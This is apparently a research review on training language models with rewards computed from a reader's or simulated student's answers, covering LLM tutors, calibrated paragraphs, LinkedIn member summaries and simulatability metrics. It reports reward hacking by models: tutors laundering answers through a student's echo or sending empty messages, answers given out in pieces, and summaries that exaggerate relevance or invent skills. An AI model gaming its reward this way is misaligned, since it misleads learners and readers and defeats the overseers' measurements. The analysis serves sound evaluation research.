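The judge wasn't instructed to check whether the tutor's mathematics was right. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues print a dialogue about a calculator problem as an example of good guidance. In the problem, someone means to press the x² key, presses the square root key by mistake and gets 9. The number entered was 81, so the answer should have been 81², or 6,561. The tutor steers the student to 81, confirms that answer and congratulates the student on working it out alone. A wrong final answer does lower the solve rate, but a judge that assesses only the tutor's style and how much it reveals can approve such a dialogue.

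### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

TutorRL's reward sets the solve rate against the penalty, since handover raises one and incurs the other. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, published in October, tried to remove this conflict by changing the test. Their method works as follows:

1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrites each problem with new numbers or a new story but the same path to the solution. For example, one problem asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53. Its variant asks the same about 34,034, and the answer is 50.
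2. The frozen student, again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempts the variant 16 times without help. This gives its success rate before tutoring.
3. The tutor and the student discuss the original problem. The tutor sees neither the variant nor the official solution to the original.
4. The researchers replace everything the tutor said with the word "(hidden)". The student sees only its own side of the dialogue and attempts the variant another 16 times.
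5. A judge decides whether the dialogue passes two *gates*. The tutor's statements must be correct, and the tutor must not hand over the solution.

The gain is the rise in the success rate divided by the largest possible rise:

gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

When a student improves, the gain is the increase in score divided by the largest increase possible, so going from 25% to 55% is a gain of 0.30/0.75 = 0.40. When the student gets worse, the gain is just the change in score. A dialogue that fails either gate receives a reward of −0.2 regardless of the gain.

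The tutor cannot prepare the student for the exact test, as with questions drawn after the conversation. But it can predict the method the test requires, because the variant always needs the same method as the original problem. The training variants are also not strictly held-out questions, because the student's results on them supply the reward. For evaluation, Macina and colleagues used 494 other problems with their own variants.

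The student model's only record of the dialogue is the text, so hiding the tutor's words leaves it with no trace of them. Macina and colleagues justify hiding them with findings that people retain much less of what they read passively than of what they produce themselves. A human student would still remember part of a good explanation, but the tutor gets no credit for that in this test.

The mask also has a loophole, which the tutor exploited during development by telling the student the answer and asking the student to repeat it. The mask left the repeated answer in place because it was part of the student's own turn. The researchers call this "answer-echo laundering", and it resembles the seller having the buyer memorize "no, yes, no". The correctness gate now also rejects dialogues in which the tutor asks the student to repeat something the tutor supplied. The researchers also saw the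 tutor send messages without content and collect the reward for progress that the student made alone. The same gate rejects dialogues in which the tutor never engages with the problem.

A tutor fails the handover gate if it gives the final answer, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or lays out the solution and leaves only arithmetic. A step phrased as a question counts the same as a step stated outright, so asking what remains after factoring out x counts as telling the student to factor out x.

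The reward also discounts gains from long messages. Each message has a budget of 150 tokens (short pieces of text), and a 300-token message counts at half value. The researchers weight each message by its length when they average these values, which avoids the problem of small talk in the measure by Abdulhai and colleagues. If a tutor adds nine five-token replies to a 300-token lecture, the average rises from 0.50 to 0.57. It would rise to 0.95 if all messages had equal weight.

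### Handover without a reward for it

To find out what each part of the method contributes, Macina and colleagues trained four versions of a tutor based on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters. One used the full method, and the other three each lacked one part. The last column shows how often a separate scoring model preferred the tutor's reply to the one a human teacher wrote at the same point in a recorded dialogue.

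| Version | Gain on the variant | Handover | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without the variant (retest on the same problem) | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Without the mask | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |

The gains are practically identical, since each has a margin of error of about 0.04. A researcher who saw only the gain would have no reason to prefer the tutor that hands over 31% of solutions to the one that hands over 61%.

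Macina and colleagues conclude that the new test stopped rewarding the tutor for handing over the solution but gave it no incentive to stop. The training method compares 16 dialogues about the same problem and makes the tutor's behavior in the better-rewarded ones more likely. Suppose the tutor hands over the solution in ten of these dialogues and teaches in six, and both groups gain 0.24 on average. The comparison then favors neither behavior, so a tutor that usually hands over solutions at the start of training continues to do so. If the gates catch all ten handovers, those dialogues earn −0.2 while the other six still average 0.24, and the difference of 0.44 leads training to favor teaching.

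The same would apply to a seller. Asking the buyer random questions about the house would give the seller a reason to explain every fact, but it wouldn't discourage habits that don't change the buyer's answers, such as flattery.

It is less clear why handover did not lower the gain. One likely reason is that the student is a language model. If the tutor explains a method and the student restates it, the restatement remains after masking, and the model can follow it as easily as a method it worked out itself. A person might do worse on the variant after copying a method than after working it out, so the same test could discourage handover if humans took it. The claim that handover makes no difference also comes from comparing the averages of the four versions. Comparing the same tutor's dialogues with and without handover would test it more directly.

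The 4B model's behavior before training doesn't show whether training without the gates preserved or strengthened a habit of handing over solutions. It handed over 17% of solutions, but it had often used up its allowance on private reasoning, so 70% of its messages reached the student empty and couldn't reveal anything. The habit differs greatly between models. Before training, Qwen3-14B handed over the solution in 98% of dialogues and Qwen3.8-27B in 9%.

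The version without the variant still had both gates, but it handed over the solution in 47% of dialogues. When the test repeats the original problem, a student that has echoed the answer can write it down again, so the tutor earns reward for handing over the solution in ways the judge misses. Changing the problem therefore appears to reduce handover too, although it isn't enough without a penalty.

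Even with the full method, the tutor still handed over solutions at a rate of 31%. Qwen3.6-27B judged the dialogues during training and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the final ones, so some of these handovers may be of a kind that the training judge accepted. The larger tutor, trained the same way from Qwen3.8-27B, handed over 9.3% of solutions, about the same as the 8.9% before training.

Macina and colleagues trained each version only once, at one model size, and tested one checkpoint of each. The margins of error account for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs. The gap between 31% and 61% is probably too large to be due entirely to chance in training, but this is less certain for the gap between 47% and 61%. The figure for the version without the mask is of little use, because 27% of its messages were empty and 40% of its dialogues broke off early.

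The gain is also a poor measure for comparing tutors in general. Two tutors that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of dialogues still had gains of 0.13 and 0.14, compared with 0.21 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave it away in 5%. Macina and colleagues infer that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts. Their comparison doesn't include a student working alone, which would show how much. The closest case is the untrained 4B model, whose messages were mostly empty and whose student gained 0.10.

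### Work the test never rewarded

Macina and colleagues also examined how training changed the 27B tutor's teaching. They used TutorMoments, a benchmark that continues real tutoring sessions with a simulated student, and had a language model sort the tutor's actions into 13 types.

| Type of action | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
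| Asking guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify a step | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Affirming the student | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The gates penalize supplying answers and restrict explaining. No part of the reward concerns asking for justification, yet the tutor's requests for it more than doubled. These requests make the student write out its reasoning, and only what the student writes can help it on the variant. Rewarding the outcome can therefore lead a tutor to a useful technique the designer didn't list.

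Under the same reward, the share of the tutor's actions that assigned independent work also fell to 0.0%. Human tutors gradually withdraw their help so that a student learns to manage alone, which benefits the student over several problems. Macina and colleagues attribute the drop to the short horizon of training. Every dialogue covered one problem and the test followed immediately, so assigning independent work used up a turn without increasing the reward.

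This matches multitask theory's prediction that an agent will neglect what the evaluation leaves out. The tutor's instructions even stated the wider goal that the student should be able to solve a similar problem alone afterward. Still, the explanation is an inference from a single comparison before and after training. A researcher could test it by training a second tutor on dialogues covering several problems in a row, with a test only at the end. If the explanation is right, independent work should reappear in those dialogues.

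Encouragement remained rare for a different reason. The original model seldom encouraged the student, and the reward did not depend on encouragement, so training left its frequency almost unchanged. A designer who wants an encouraging tutor cannot expect to get one by rewarding only mathematics test results.

### Tutors that read the rubric

The experiments so far changed the tutor's reward. Macina and colleagues also tested what happens when a tutor is told how it will be scored but is not trained further. They ran five models on 100 TutorMoments situations, first with a plain prompt and then with one that included the benchmark's *rubric*, its list of scoring criteria. Gemini 3.7 Flash played the student, and Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned scores from 0 to 1. *Scaffolding* means support that helps a student take the next step, and *rigor* means pressing the student for reasons. Each cell gives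 the score without the rubric and then with it.

| Tutor | Scaffolding | Rigor | Avoiding too much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.31 → 0.60 | 0.52 → 0.81 |
| Trained tutor, 27B | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.44 → 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.31 → 0.83 | 0.75 → 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.40 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.83 → 0.98 | 0.48 → 0.92 | 0.67 → 0.97 |

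With the plain prompt, the trained tutor scored best on scaffolding and on avoiding too much help. With the rubric, the three commercial models overtook it on rigor and on avoiding too much help. The ranking of the tutors therefore depends on whether they know the criteria. A developer who compares agents on a belief score would face the same problem if only some of them had read the questionnaire.

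The higher scores may reflect better teaching, since the rubric asks tutors to press for reasons, as good teachers do. The models could also have learned to display what the judge looks for without helping the student. To tell which happened, a researcher would have to give the students the same test after both kinds of dialogue, which this comparison did not do. Disclosing a list of questions about a house is more dangerous than disclosing such a rubric, because "ask about size and garage" does not describe how to inform a buyer well.

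Macina and colleagues report that the rubric barely changed the trained tutor's mix of actions, and they conclude that training had already produced the desired behavior. But the tutor's rigor score rose from 0.44 to 0.67, so it still responded to information about the scoring, though less than the commercial models did.

### Two handover figures for the same tutor

The two tutoring papers report very different handover rates for TutorRL. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measured handover in 5.4% of dialogues when the model was trained with the strongest penalty. Macina and colleagues measured it in 83% of dialogues with their version of TutorRL. They do not state which penalty that version was trained with, but the highest rate for any penalized version in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' table is 25.1%. The rates for the untrained model differ almost as much, at 29% in the first paper and 93% in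 the second.

Different definitions are probably part of the explanation. The first paper's judge allows a tutor to clarify and correct as long as it doesn't give away the answer or the key steps too early. The second paper's rules also reject a tutor that names the method before the student's first attempt or that hides a key step in a question. The papers also used different judge models, Gemma 3 27B in the first and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the second, and gave the students different instructions.

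Training also reduced handover by different amounts in the two papers. In the first, a penalty of 1.5 reduced it by more than four fifths compared with the untrained model, while in the second, TutorRL had only about a ninth less handover than the same untrained model. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a different model as the judge in testing but gave it the same instructions, so they tested the tutor on the definition of handover it had trained on. They also report that tutors with low penalties learned to give away answers in pieces, for example by asking for the sum of 2 and 3.

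TutorRL may therefore have learned to avoid handover as one set of instructions defines it, while still doing what a stricter definition would count as handover. This would be Goodhart pressure on the penalty rather than on the test. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a judge that flags 93% of an ordinary model's dialogues leaves little room to detect an improvement. Running both judges on the same dialogues would show how much of the difference is due to the definition.

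### Training a more realistic student

In all these experiments, the reward depends on how a language model reacts to the tutor. The student's instructions also encourage it to cooperate because its teacher knows more mathematics, though not all real pupils believe this about their teachers. In a survey of the field, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) warn that if a simulated student is easy to exploit, training can reward the wrong behavior without anyone noticing. A natural remedy is to make the simulated student more like a real one.

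Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, built simulated students from the records of real learners in chess, English writing and mathematics. They trained a small model on the combined records of many learners, then adapted a copy to each of 60 individuals. They judged the simulators on two properties. *Fidelity* is how well a simulator reproduces what the learner did, including mistakes. *Responsiveness* is how often it reaches the correct answer after reading a tutor's guidance. The table compares the simulators with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model prompted to play the same learners.

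| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The improvement in fidelity is large in chess and small in the other two subjects. Responsiveness is a questionable goal because a simulator that always ends up with the right answer gets a perfect score, even though real learners often misunderstand good advice. For chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the guidance afterward, so how the real learner would have responded to it is unknown. If a simulator learns too readily, a tutor would earn reward for explanations that fail with people.

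Yang and colleagues then used the chess simulator to train a tutor. The tutor comments on a player's bad move, the simulated player chooses again, and the reward depends on how much better the new move is according to Stockfish, a chess program. As with TutorRL, the student sees the tutor's words while retrying the same problem, so the tutor can easily earn the reward by naming the best move. The simulated player chose the intended move in over 99% of cases when the guidance diagnosed the error and explained the correction directly, and in 76% when the guidance consisted of questions.

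Competitive players rated comments from three tutors without knowing which tutor had written each one. One tutor had no reinforcement learning, one had trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated player, and one had trained with StudentSim.

| Tutor | Comments without a misleading error | Guidance (1–5) | Personalization (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the player | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
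| StudentSim as the player | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with StudentSim did best on every measure, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to the better simulator. But its reward also included a score that penalized comments misdescribing the board and another that favored comments in the intended teaching style. These scores correspond closely to accuracy and personalization, the measures on which the tutor improved most. On guidance, which these scores reward less directly, it led the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 by only 0.23 points.

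Yang and colleagues argue that the added scores are a benefit of their simulator, because they are computed from its internal states, and a closed model such as GPT-5.4 does not expose such states. However, a researcher could multiply the reward from GPT-5.4's moves by the same two scores, or train with StudentSim's moves alone. Either experiment would separate the value of a realistic student from the value of checking the tutor's comments. The training used the general simulator rather than the individual ones, so the ratings don't measure the benefit of imitating a particular learner.

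The study also had only eight raters and 74 annotations. The percentages correspond to 56, 53 and 67 acceptable comments out of 74, so the apparent harm from training with GPT-5.4 is a difference of three comments. The players judged the quality of the comments and did not play better or worse chess as a result of them.

Evidence from real learners is scarce in this field. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of tutoring with language models and found that 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, while only 34 reported any later result for a learner or a task. They argue that claims about learning require real learners. They cite a study by Chung and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to choose the order of practice problems in a high school over five months. The students did better on an unassisted final exam than students who received the problems in a fixed order. The algorithm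 controlled which problem came next, so it had far less opportunity for handover than a tutor that writes its own explanations.

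## Experiments with texts scored by a reader's answers

A model that writes texts can earn a reward in much the same way as a tutor. The model writes a text, a reader answers questions with the text in view, and the reward depends on the answers. Because there is no conversation, the model can't adjust to the reader, and it is easier to trace how particular words lead to particular answers.

### Paragraphs that state how sure they are

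Language models often make false claims with complete confidence. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model to attach confidence to its claims, for instance by writing that something has a 30% chance of being true. They call a model *linguistically calibrated* if its readers can make calibrated forecasts, meaning that answers readers give a 70% chance of being right are right about 70% of the time.

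Each round of training works as follows:

1. The researchers take a question with a known answer from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. One question concerns a classic book where a boy hides in a barrel of apples aboard a ship.
2. A language model turns the question into a request for a paragraph about that book.
3. The writer, the small model Llama 2 7B, produces the paragraph.
4. A reader sees the original question and the paragraph, and gives a probability to each possible answer.
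5. The writer's reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer, *Treasure Island*.

The writer never sees the question the reader will answer, but can easily predict it because the request contains nearly all of it.

The logarithm is a strictly proper scoring rule. Suppose the evidence available to the writer favors *Treasure Island* with 60% probability and *Kidnapped* with 40%. A paragraph that passes on these figures has an expected reward of −0.67. A paragraph that claims certainty about *Treasure Island* has an expected reward of −3.68, because it loses heavily in the 40% of cases where it is wrong. (Band and colleagues count a probability of zero as 0.0001, which limits the loss to 9.21.)

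Band and colleagues trained a *surrogate reader* because having a person or a large commercial model read every paragraph would have been slow and expensive. One small model lists the answers that a paragraph offers to the question, and another gives each answer a probability. They trained both on readings by Claude 2, an Anthropic model.

The surrogate judges each answer separately, so its probabilities may not add up to 100%. A writer could exploit this by declaring that the book is certainly *Treasure Island* and also certainly *Kidnapped*. If the surrogate gave both answers 100%, the reward would be zero, the highest possible, whichever book was right. Band and colleagues therefore subtract five times the difference between 1 and the sum of the probabilities, which reduces the reward in this example from zero to −5. They prove that any factor above 1 makes the reward strictly proper again.

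A second penalty limits how far the writer drifts from its *starting model*, the version before reinforcement learning. It equals 0.1 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the paragraph's probability under the current model to its probability under the starting model. A paragraph that has become 1,000 times as likely incurs a penalty of 0.69, about what the writer gains by doubling the probability the reader gives the right answer. Band and colleagues use this penalty to discourage the writer from exploiting the surrogate, for instance with odd phrases that only the surrogate would interpret as a confident answer.

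The starting model was a version of Llama that could already express confidence. To make it, Band and colleagues had Llama write eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 requests. Claude then merged each set of eight into one paragraph, stating more confidence in claims that appeared more often, and Band and colleagues trained Llama to imitate the merged paragraphs.

### Other questions, biographies and human readers

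To measure calibration, Band and colleagues grouped forecasts by the probability of the reader's top answer. The *calibration error* is the average gap between that probability and the share of correct answers in the group. The table compares the starting model with the model after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Calibration error, start | Calibration error, trained | Accuracy, start → trained |
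|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated reader | 0.166 | 0.108 | 61.0% → 64.7% |
| *Jeopardy!* quiz questions, simulated reader | 0.162 | 0.088 | 62.5% → 65.7% |
| School and college science, simulated reader | 0.313 | 0.213 | 54.9% → 56.9% |
| Biomedical questions, simulated reader | 0.389 | 0.342 | 38.5% → 38.9% |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 0.163 | 0.116 | 57.4% → 60.1% |
| Biographies, each claim checked | 0.301 | 0.266 | 44.5% → 46.8% |

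Calibration improved in every test, including those on subjects the writer had not trained on. It was still poor on biomedical questions, where the readers' confidence differed from their accuracy by 34 points on average. For comparison, a version of Llama trained to give correct answers had a calibration error of 0.367 on TriviaQA, but this is weak evidence about its style. The model states no confidence, so the evaluation counts every answer as 100% certain, and the error equals the share of wrong answers.

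The results with human readers are good evidence that the writer had not merely found phrases that fool the surrogate. If it had, human readers should have made much worse forecasts than the simulated reader, but their error was 0.116, compared with 0.108 for the simulated reader. The human result is also more independent, because the simulated reader was Claude, the model whose readings the surrogate had learned to imitate.

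The human test differed greatly from a questionnaire about beliefs. Crowdworkers saw the question, the paragraph and the correct answer, and were told to ignore what they already knew. They reported how much confidence the paragraph, read literally, expressed in its top answer, and whether that answer was right. Band and colleagues also removed the labels of five of the 15 workers because those labels had come to agree too little with Claude's, which makes the human readers somewhat more similar to the simulated one. The workers had no opinion to defend and no writer to please, so the test couldn't detect answer influence.

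The biographies come closest to testing beliefs that the questions don't cover. The writer received only a person's name, with no single question to show which claim would matter. Claude split each of 500 biographies into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The gain from reinforcement learning was smaller here than on TriviaQA, and Band and colleagues note that their models tended to make less precise claims, which are more often true. The check also covers only the claims a biography contains, so a text isn't penalized for omitting the most important event of a person's life, even though its reader doesn't learn of it.

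### Summaries that help a reader predict

Rewards of this kind predate Band and colleagues' work. In 2018 and 2019, researchers trained summarization systems with fill-in-the-blank questions. They removed a name or other key word from a sentence about the source article and rewarded the system if a reader model could restore the word from the summary. A summary could do well on such questions by keeping the right names next to the right words, even if it explained little.

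*High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, which the job platform LinkedIn uses to summarize its members. A small language model reads about 5,000 tokens of a member's profile, professional records, searches and job applications, and writes a short summary. A larger, frozen model reads only the summary and a job posting, and predicts whether the member applied for the job. The small model isn't told which posting the larger model will get, but the question is always whether the member applied.

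Arora and colleagues compared several rewards. The simplest pays 1 if the reader's prediction is right and 0 otherwise. Another also depends on the reader's confidence:

reward = ln p(yes) − ln p(no) if the member applied, and the negative of this if not.

A third reward scores the reader's ranking of several jobs. Training on each of the three raised the reward on later data, but Arora and colleagues found the confidence reward especially prone to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in a way the designer did not intend. In their example, a summary of a system administrator under the simplest reward mentions Windows, Linux, Azure, network security and the jobs the person is applying for. Under the confidence reward, the summary mostly repeats that the person applies for jobs in cloud engineering and database administration. It omits Linux and Azure and concludes that "the relevance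 score for these job types is extremely high".

Arora and colleagues conclude that the confidence reward favors a few decisive facts over details that change the prediction only slightly, but their measurements only partly support this. They used OpenAI's o1 model to judge the summaries, and human annotators checked its scores.

| Reward | Accuracy | Coverage | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 89.5% | 80.7% | 94% |
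| Reader's confidence | 84.7% | 80.1% | 75% |
| Ranking of jobs | 89% | 78.7% | 96% |

The confidence reward clearly lowered accuracy and conciseness but hardly changed coverage. Coverage is the share of input sources that the summary reflects, so a summary can mention every source and still leave out most of what each contains. The evidence that the summaries became narrower therefore comes from the researchers' own reading of them.

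The formula also rewards exaggeration, which Arora and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose a member applies for 60% of jobs of a certain type. The expected reward is 0.08 if the summary leads the reader to forecast 60%, but 0.59 if it leads the reader to forecast 95%. The reward is therefore not a proper scoring rule. Band and colleagues use the logarithm, which is a proper scoring rule, and under it the same exaggeration lowers the expected reward from −0.67 to −1.23.

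Arora and colleagues limit rewards to between −4 and 6 to keep extreme values from dominating the training, but this strengthens the incentive to make the reader certain. If the reader is practically certain that the member will apply, the writer gets 6 when the reader is right and −4 when the reader is wrong. Even if members apply for only half of these jobs, certainty scores 1 on average, while an honest forecast of 50% scores 0. One would expect such a reward to produce a sentence calling someone highly relevant to any job in cloud engineering. The simplest reward gives no bonus for certainty, because a correct forecast scores the same at 60% as at 99%.

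The writer also answered the reader's question directly. Without a restriction on format, it sometimes added an unrequested ranked list of jobs that the member might want. For one member, the list began with warehouse manager and assistant manager. Such a list can improve the reader's predictions, but Arora and colleagues could not reliably verify it for every member, so they subtracted 1 whenever the writer produced more than one paragraph. This penalty detects a separate list but not a recommendation within a single paragraph, such as the one in the system administrator's summary.

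The summaries also grew longer during training, since longer texts are more likely to contain something that sways the reader. Arora and colleagues added a penalty of 0.00001 times the square of the number of tokens above 150. The penalty is 0.23 for a summary of 300 tokens and 1.6 for one of 550. With this penalty, the length settled at about 150 tokens.

A summary can help the reader even when its claims have no basis in the member's data. One profile contained only a current job and an education, and the summary added leadership, public speaking and proficiency in Microsoft Office. Arora and colleagues present this as a way to fill gaps in sparse profiles. Such guesses may well improve predictions on average, but a human recruiter would take them for facts about this person. The reward depends on predicting the application, so a false belief about the member's software skills lowers the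 reward only if it makes that prediction worse.

The summaries were useful for LinkedIn's purpose. In a two-week test on the live site, job applications rose by 1.2% compared with a system that used hand-designed features. In a survey, 20 LinkedIn employees rated the summaries of themselves an average of 4.0 out of 5 for content and 4.05 for factual accuracy. The live test mostly measures the kind of behavior the reward targeted. The survey covered the summary as a whole but had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether training on the reward improved or harmed the beliefs readers form about a member from the summaries.

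### Explanations that give away the answer

Researchers also use a reader's answers to evaluate explanations of a model's behavior. A model is *simulatable* to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs. If an observer predicts them better after reading an explanation, the explanation seems to have conveyed something about how the model works.

An observer may also succeed because the explanation gives away the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a multiple-choice question about what marathon runners risk when they push themselves too hard. The choices are passing out, death and exhaustion, and the explanation says that someone who runs too hard is likely to be exhausted. An observer can pick the third choice without reading the question. This is called *label leakage*, and it is common in explanations written by people too. Hase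 and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the human explanations in one collection gave away the answer, and about 97% in another.

Hase and colleagues do not regard leakage as a fault in itself, since a good explanation often mentions its conclusion. They want to measure what an explanation contributes beyond that. A simulated observer, a small language model called T5, makes three predictions for each case:

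- one from the input and the explanation
- one from the input alone
- one from the explanation alone

If the third prediction is right, the explanation counts as leaking. The gain in a single case is 1 if the observer is right only with the explanation, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. The *leakage-adjusted score* (LAS) is

LAS = ½ (average gain in leaking cases + average gain in nonleaking cases).

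Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. In these 80 cases, the observer makes 60 correct predictions from the input alone and 76 with the explanation, a gain of 0.20. In the other 20, the explanations reduce correct predictions from 10 to 8, a gain of −0.10. The overall gain is 0.14, but the LAS is only 0.05 because it gives the two groups equal weight despite their different sizes.

The adjustment reduces the credit for giving away answers but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model states its output in 97 of 100 explanations and writes something useless in the other three. If the observer is right 70% of the time without explanations and always right when it sees the output, the average gain is 0.30 in the leaking cases and 0 in the rest. The LAS is then 0.15, although none of the explanations describes how the model works. The three useless explanations carry half the weight, so one more correct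 prediction among them would raise the score by 0.17. If every explanation leaks, the second group is empty and the score is undefined.

Hase and colleagues also trained explainers to help a simulated observer while penalizing explanations that merely restate the output. This improved LAS in some settings. The tutoring experiments similarly needed a separate penalty for handover alongside the reward for a student's success.

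Leakage can be hard to recognize because an explanation can reveal the answer without naming it. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) studies models that judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. Explanations usually take the form "A is a B" when the verdict is that the statement follows, and "A is not a B" when the verdict is contradiction, so an observer can learn to infer the verdict from the grammar. This is close to wording exploitation, since the observer answers correctly without understanding anything about A or B.

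Sia and colleagues also object that a score based on an outside model depends on which model is used, so two observers can give the same explanation of the same output different scores. Their alternative tests the explained model directly. Suppose the model labels "a dog is barking at a girl" as true, and its explanation is that the dog is an animal. It should then also label "an animal is barking at the girl" as true. If it doesn't, the explanation misdescribes the model's behavior. This test doesn't rely on an observer's predictions, which an explanation could influence, but it works only for explanations that imply something about a new case.

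### Naming the class beats every other method

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) shows how easily leakage can decide a comparison between explanations. It examines ConSim, a method that some of the same researchers had published a year earlier. ConSim uses language models as simulated observers of text classifiers, models that sort texts into categories. One classifier, for instance, labels the person in a short biography as a dentist, a physician or a surgeon.

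In each run, the simulated observer first reads a description of the task. Depending on the version, it also sees 20 texts with the classifier's decisions, explanations of these decisions, or both. It then predicts the classifier's decisions on 20 new texts, without explanations. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier got about half of them wrong. An observer that always gives the true category therefore scores about 50%, and it can only do better by predicting some of the classifier's mistakes.

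Explanations made little difference. Poché and colleagues tested three kinds: lists of concepts that the classifier seems to use, marks showing which words influenced it, and reasons written by a language model. For three of the four simulated observers, the lists of concepts helped most, but they generally raised the score by only one to three points. Explanations lowered the score for the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. On film reviews, observers who received no examples or explanations gave the true verdict more than 90% of the time, while agreement with the classifier stayed between 45% and 53% in every version. They were judging the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's decisions. Telling the observer to reproduce those decisions, even when it disagreed with them, generally lowered the scores.

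ConSim addresses this by replacing the category names with labels such as Class_0 and Class_1, so the observer has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with a deliberately useless explanation called *classes-as-concepts*, which gives the category itself as the concept behind the decision, so that Class_0 goes with "surgeon". This doesn't explain why the classifier takes someone for a surgeon, but it reveals what the label means, so the observer can classify the new texts itself.

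The useless explanation's advantage depended on the format of the test. When the labels were anonymous, it scored 0.022 higher than the best of the six methods for extracting concepts and 0.138 higher than no explanation, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the category names were visible, its score differed from that of no explanation by only 0.002, well within chance.

The lead over the best method is small, about two predictions in 100, perhaps because the other methods leak as well. For dentists, the best method lists words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", which identify the profession almost as clearly as its name. A weaker method lists "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty". When the names were visible, the two methods had the same average score on this set of professions. The differences under anonymous labels could therefore at least partly reflect how recognizably each method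 describes the categories, though the study doesn't measure how much.

The result with anonymous labels comes from one simulated observer, Qwen-3.5-9B, and only from explanations based on concepts. All the observers were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, and the tasks were familiar ones that they had probably met in training. Poché and colleagues make five recommendations for such evaluations:

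- Choose many cases in which the explained model is wrong.
- Include a baseline that does nothing except leak the labels.
- Use several simulated observers, preferably capable ones, and report the results for each.
- Repeat the test often enough to get stable estimates, and report the size of an effect as well as its statistical significance.
- Use new or difficult tasks that the observer can't solve from prior knowledge.

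The second recommendation applies most directly to a belief score. A researcher who evaluates AI sellers could include a crude one that recites the expected answers, "no, yes, no", and explains nothing. If this seller scores as well as the others, the score does not distinguish informing a buyer from supplying answers. The researcher should also record what buyers answer before they meet any seller, because every seller looks informative if buyers can already guess the answers, such as that a house in the suburbs has a garage.

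### What kept the calibrated paragraphs from becoming answer sheets

Poché and colleagues' baseline wins by supplying a key to the labels, and LinkedIn's writer put recommendations into its summaries. Band and colleagues report no comparable collapse, partly because their task hardly allows it. A paragraph about the book with the apple barrel ought to name the book, so giving the reader the answer is what the user wanted, whereas giving a student the answer in tutoring is handover.

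The equivalent failure would be a paragraph that gets the expected answer right and neglects everything else. The version of Llama trained for correct answers wrote one that names *Treasure Island*, which earns full credit, but says that the boy hides on a ship already carrying the treasure and escapes with the treasure when pirates attack. In the novel, the ship is still on its way to the island and the pirates are part of the crew. A reader would answer the quiz question correctly but misunderstand the plot.

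Several features of Band and colleagues' method may have protected the rest of the paragraph. The reward is strictly proper, so bluffing lowers the writer's expected reward. The writer can't see the correct answer and has to rely on what it learned in training. The questions cover thousands of topics. The penalty for drift keeps the writer close to a starting model that already attached confidence to claims throughout its paragraphs. Finally, the researchers saved versions during training, took the five with the highest surrogate reward, and kept the one with the best calibration as measured with Claude. This last step would probably have eliminated a version that had learned to exploit only the surrogate.

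The experiment does not separate these causes. Comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning shows the effect of the whole stage, and the results include no reinforcement learning run without the penalty for drift. The model trained for correct answers had both a different reward and a different starting model, so comparing against it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward either.

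The results on biographies suggest that the starting model matters a great deal. A version of Llama trained by imitation to write factual paragraphs without stating confidence had a calibration error of 0.619. Training by imitation to state confidence gave an error of 0.301, and reinforcement learning lowered this only to 0.266. About nine tenths of the difference between the first and last figures therefore arose before any reader's answers had affected the writer. The reward may have done little more than preserve the model's existing habit of stating confidence, with help from the penalty for drift.

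Arora and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of the reward better, because the writers rewarded for correct predictions and those rewarded for the reader's confidence had the same penalty for drift. The confidence reward produced less accurate and more repetitive summaries, probably because of the reward itself, although training runs can also differ by chance. A comparison with Band and colleagues' project can't show whether a proper scoring rule prevented similar problems in its paragraphs, because the two projects also differ in the strength of the penalty for drift, the training method and the type of question.

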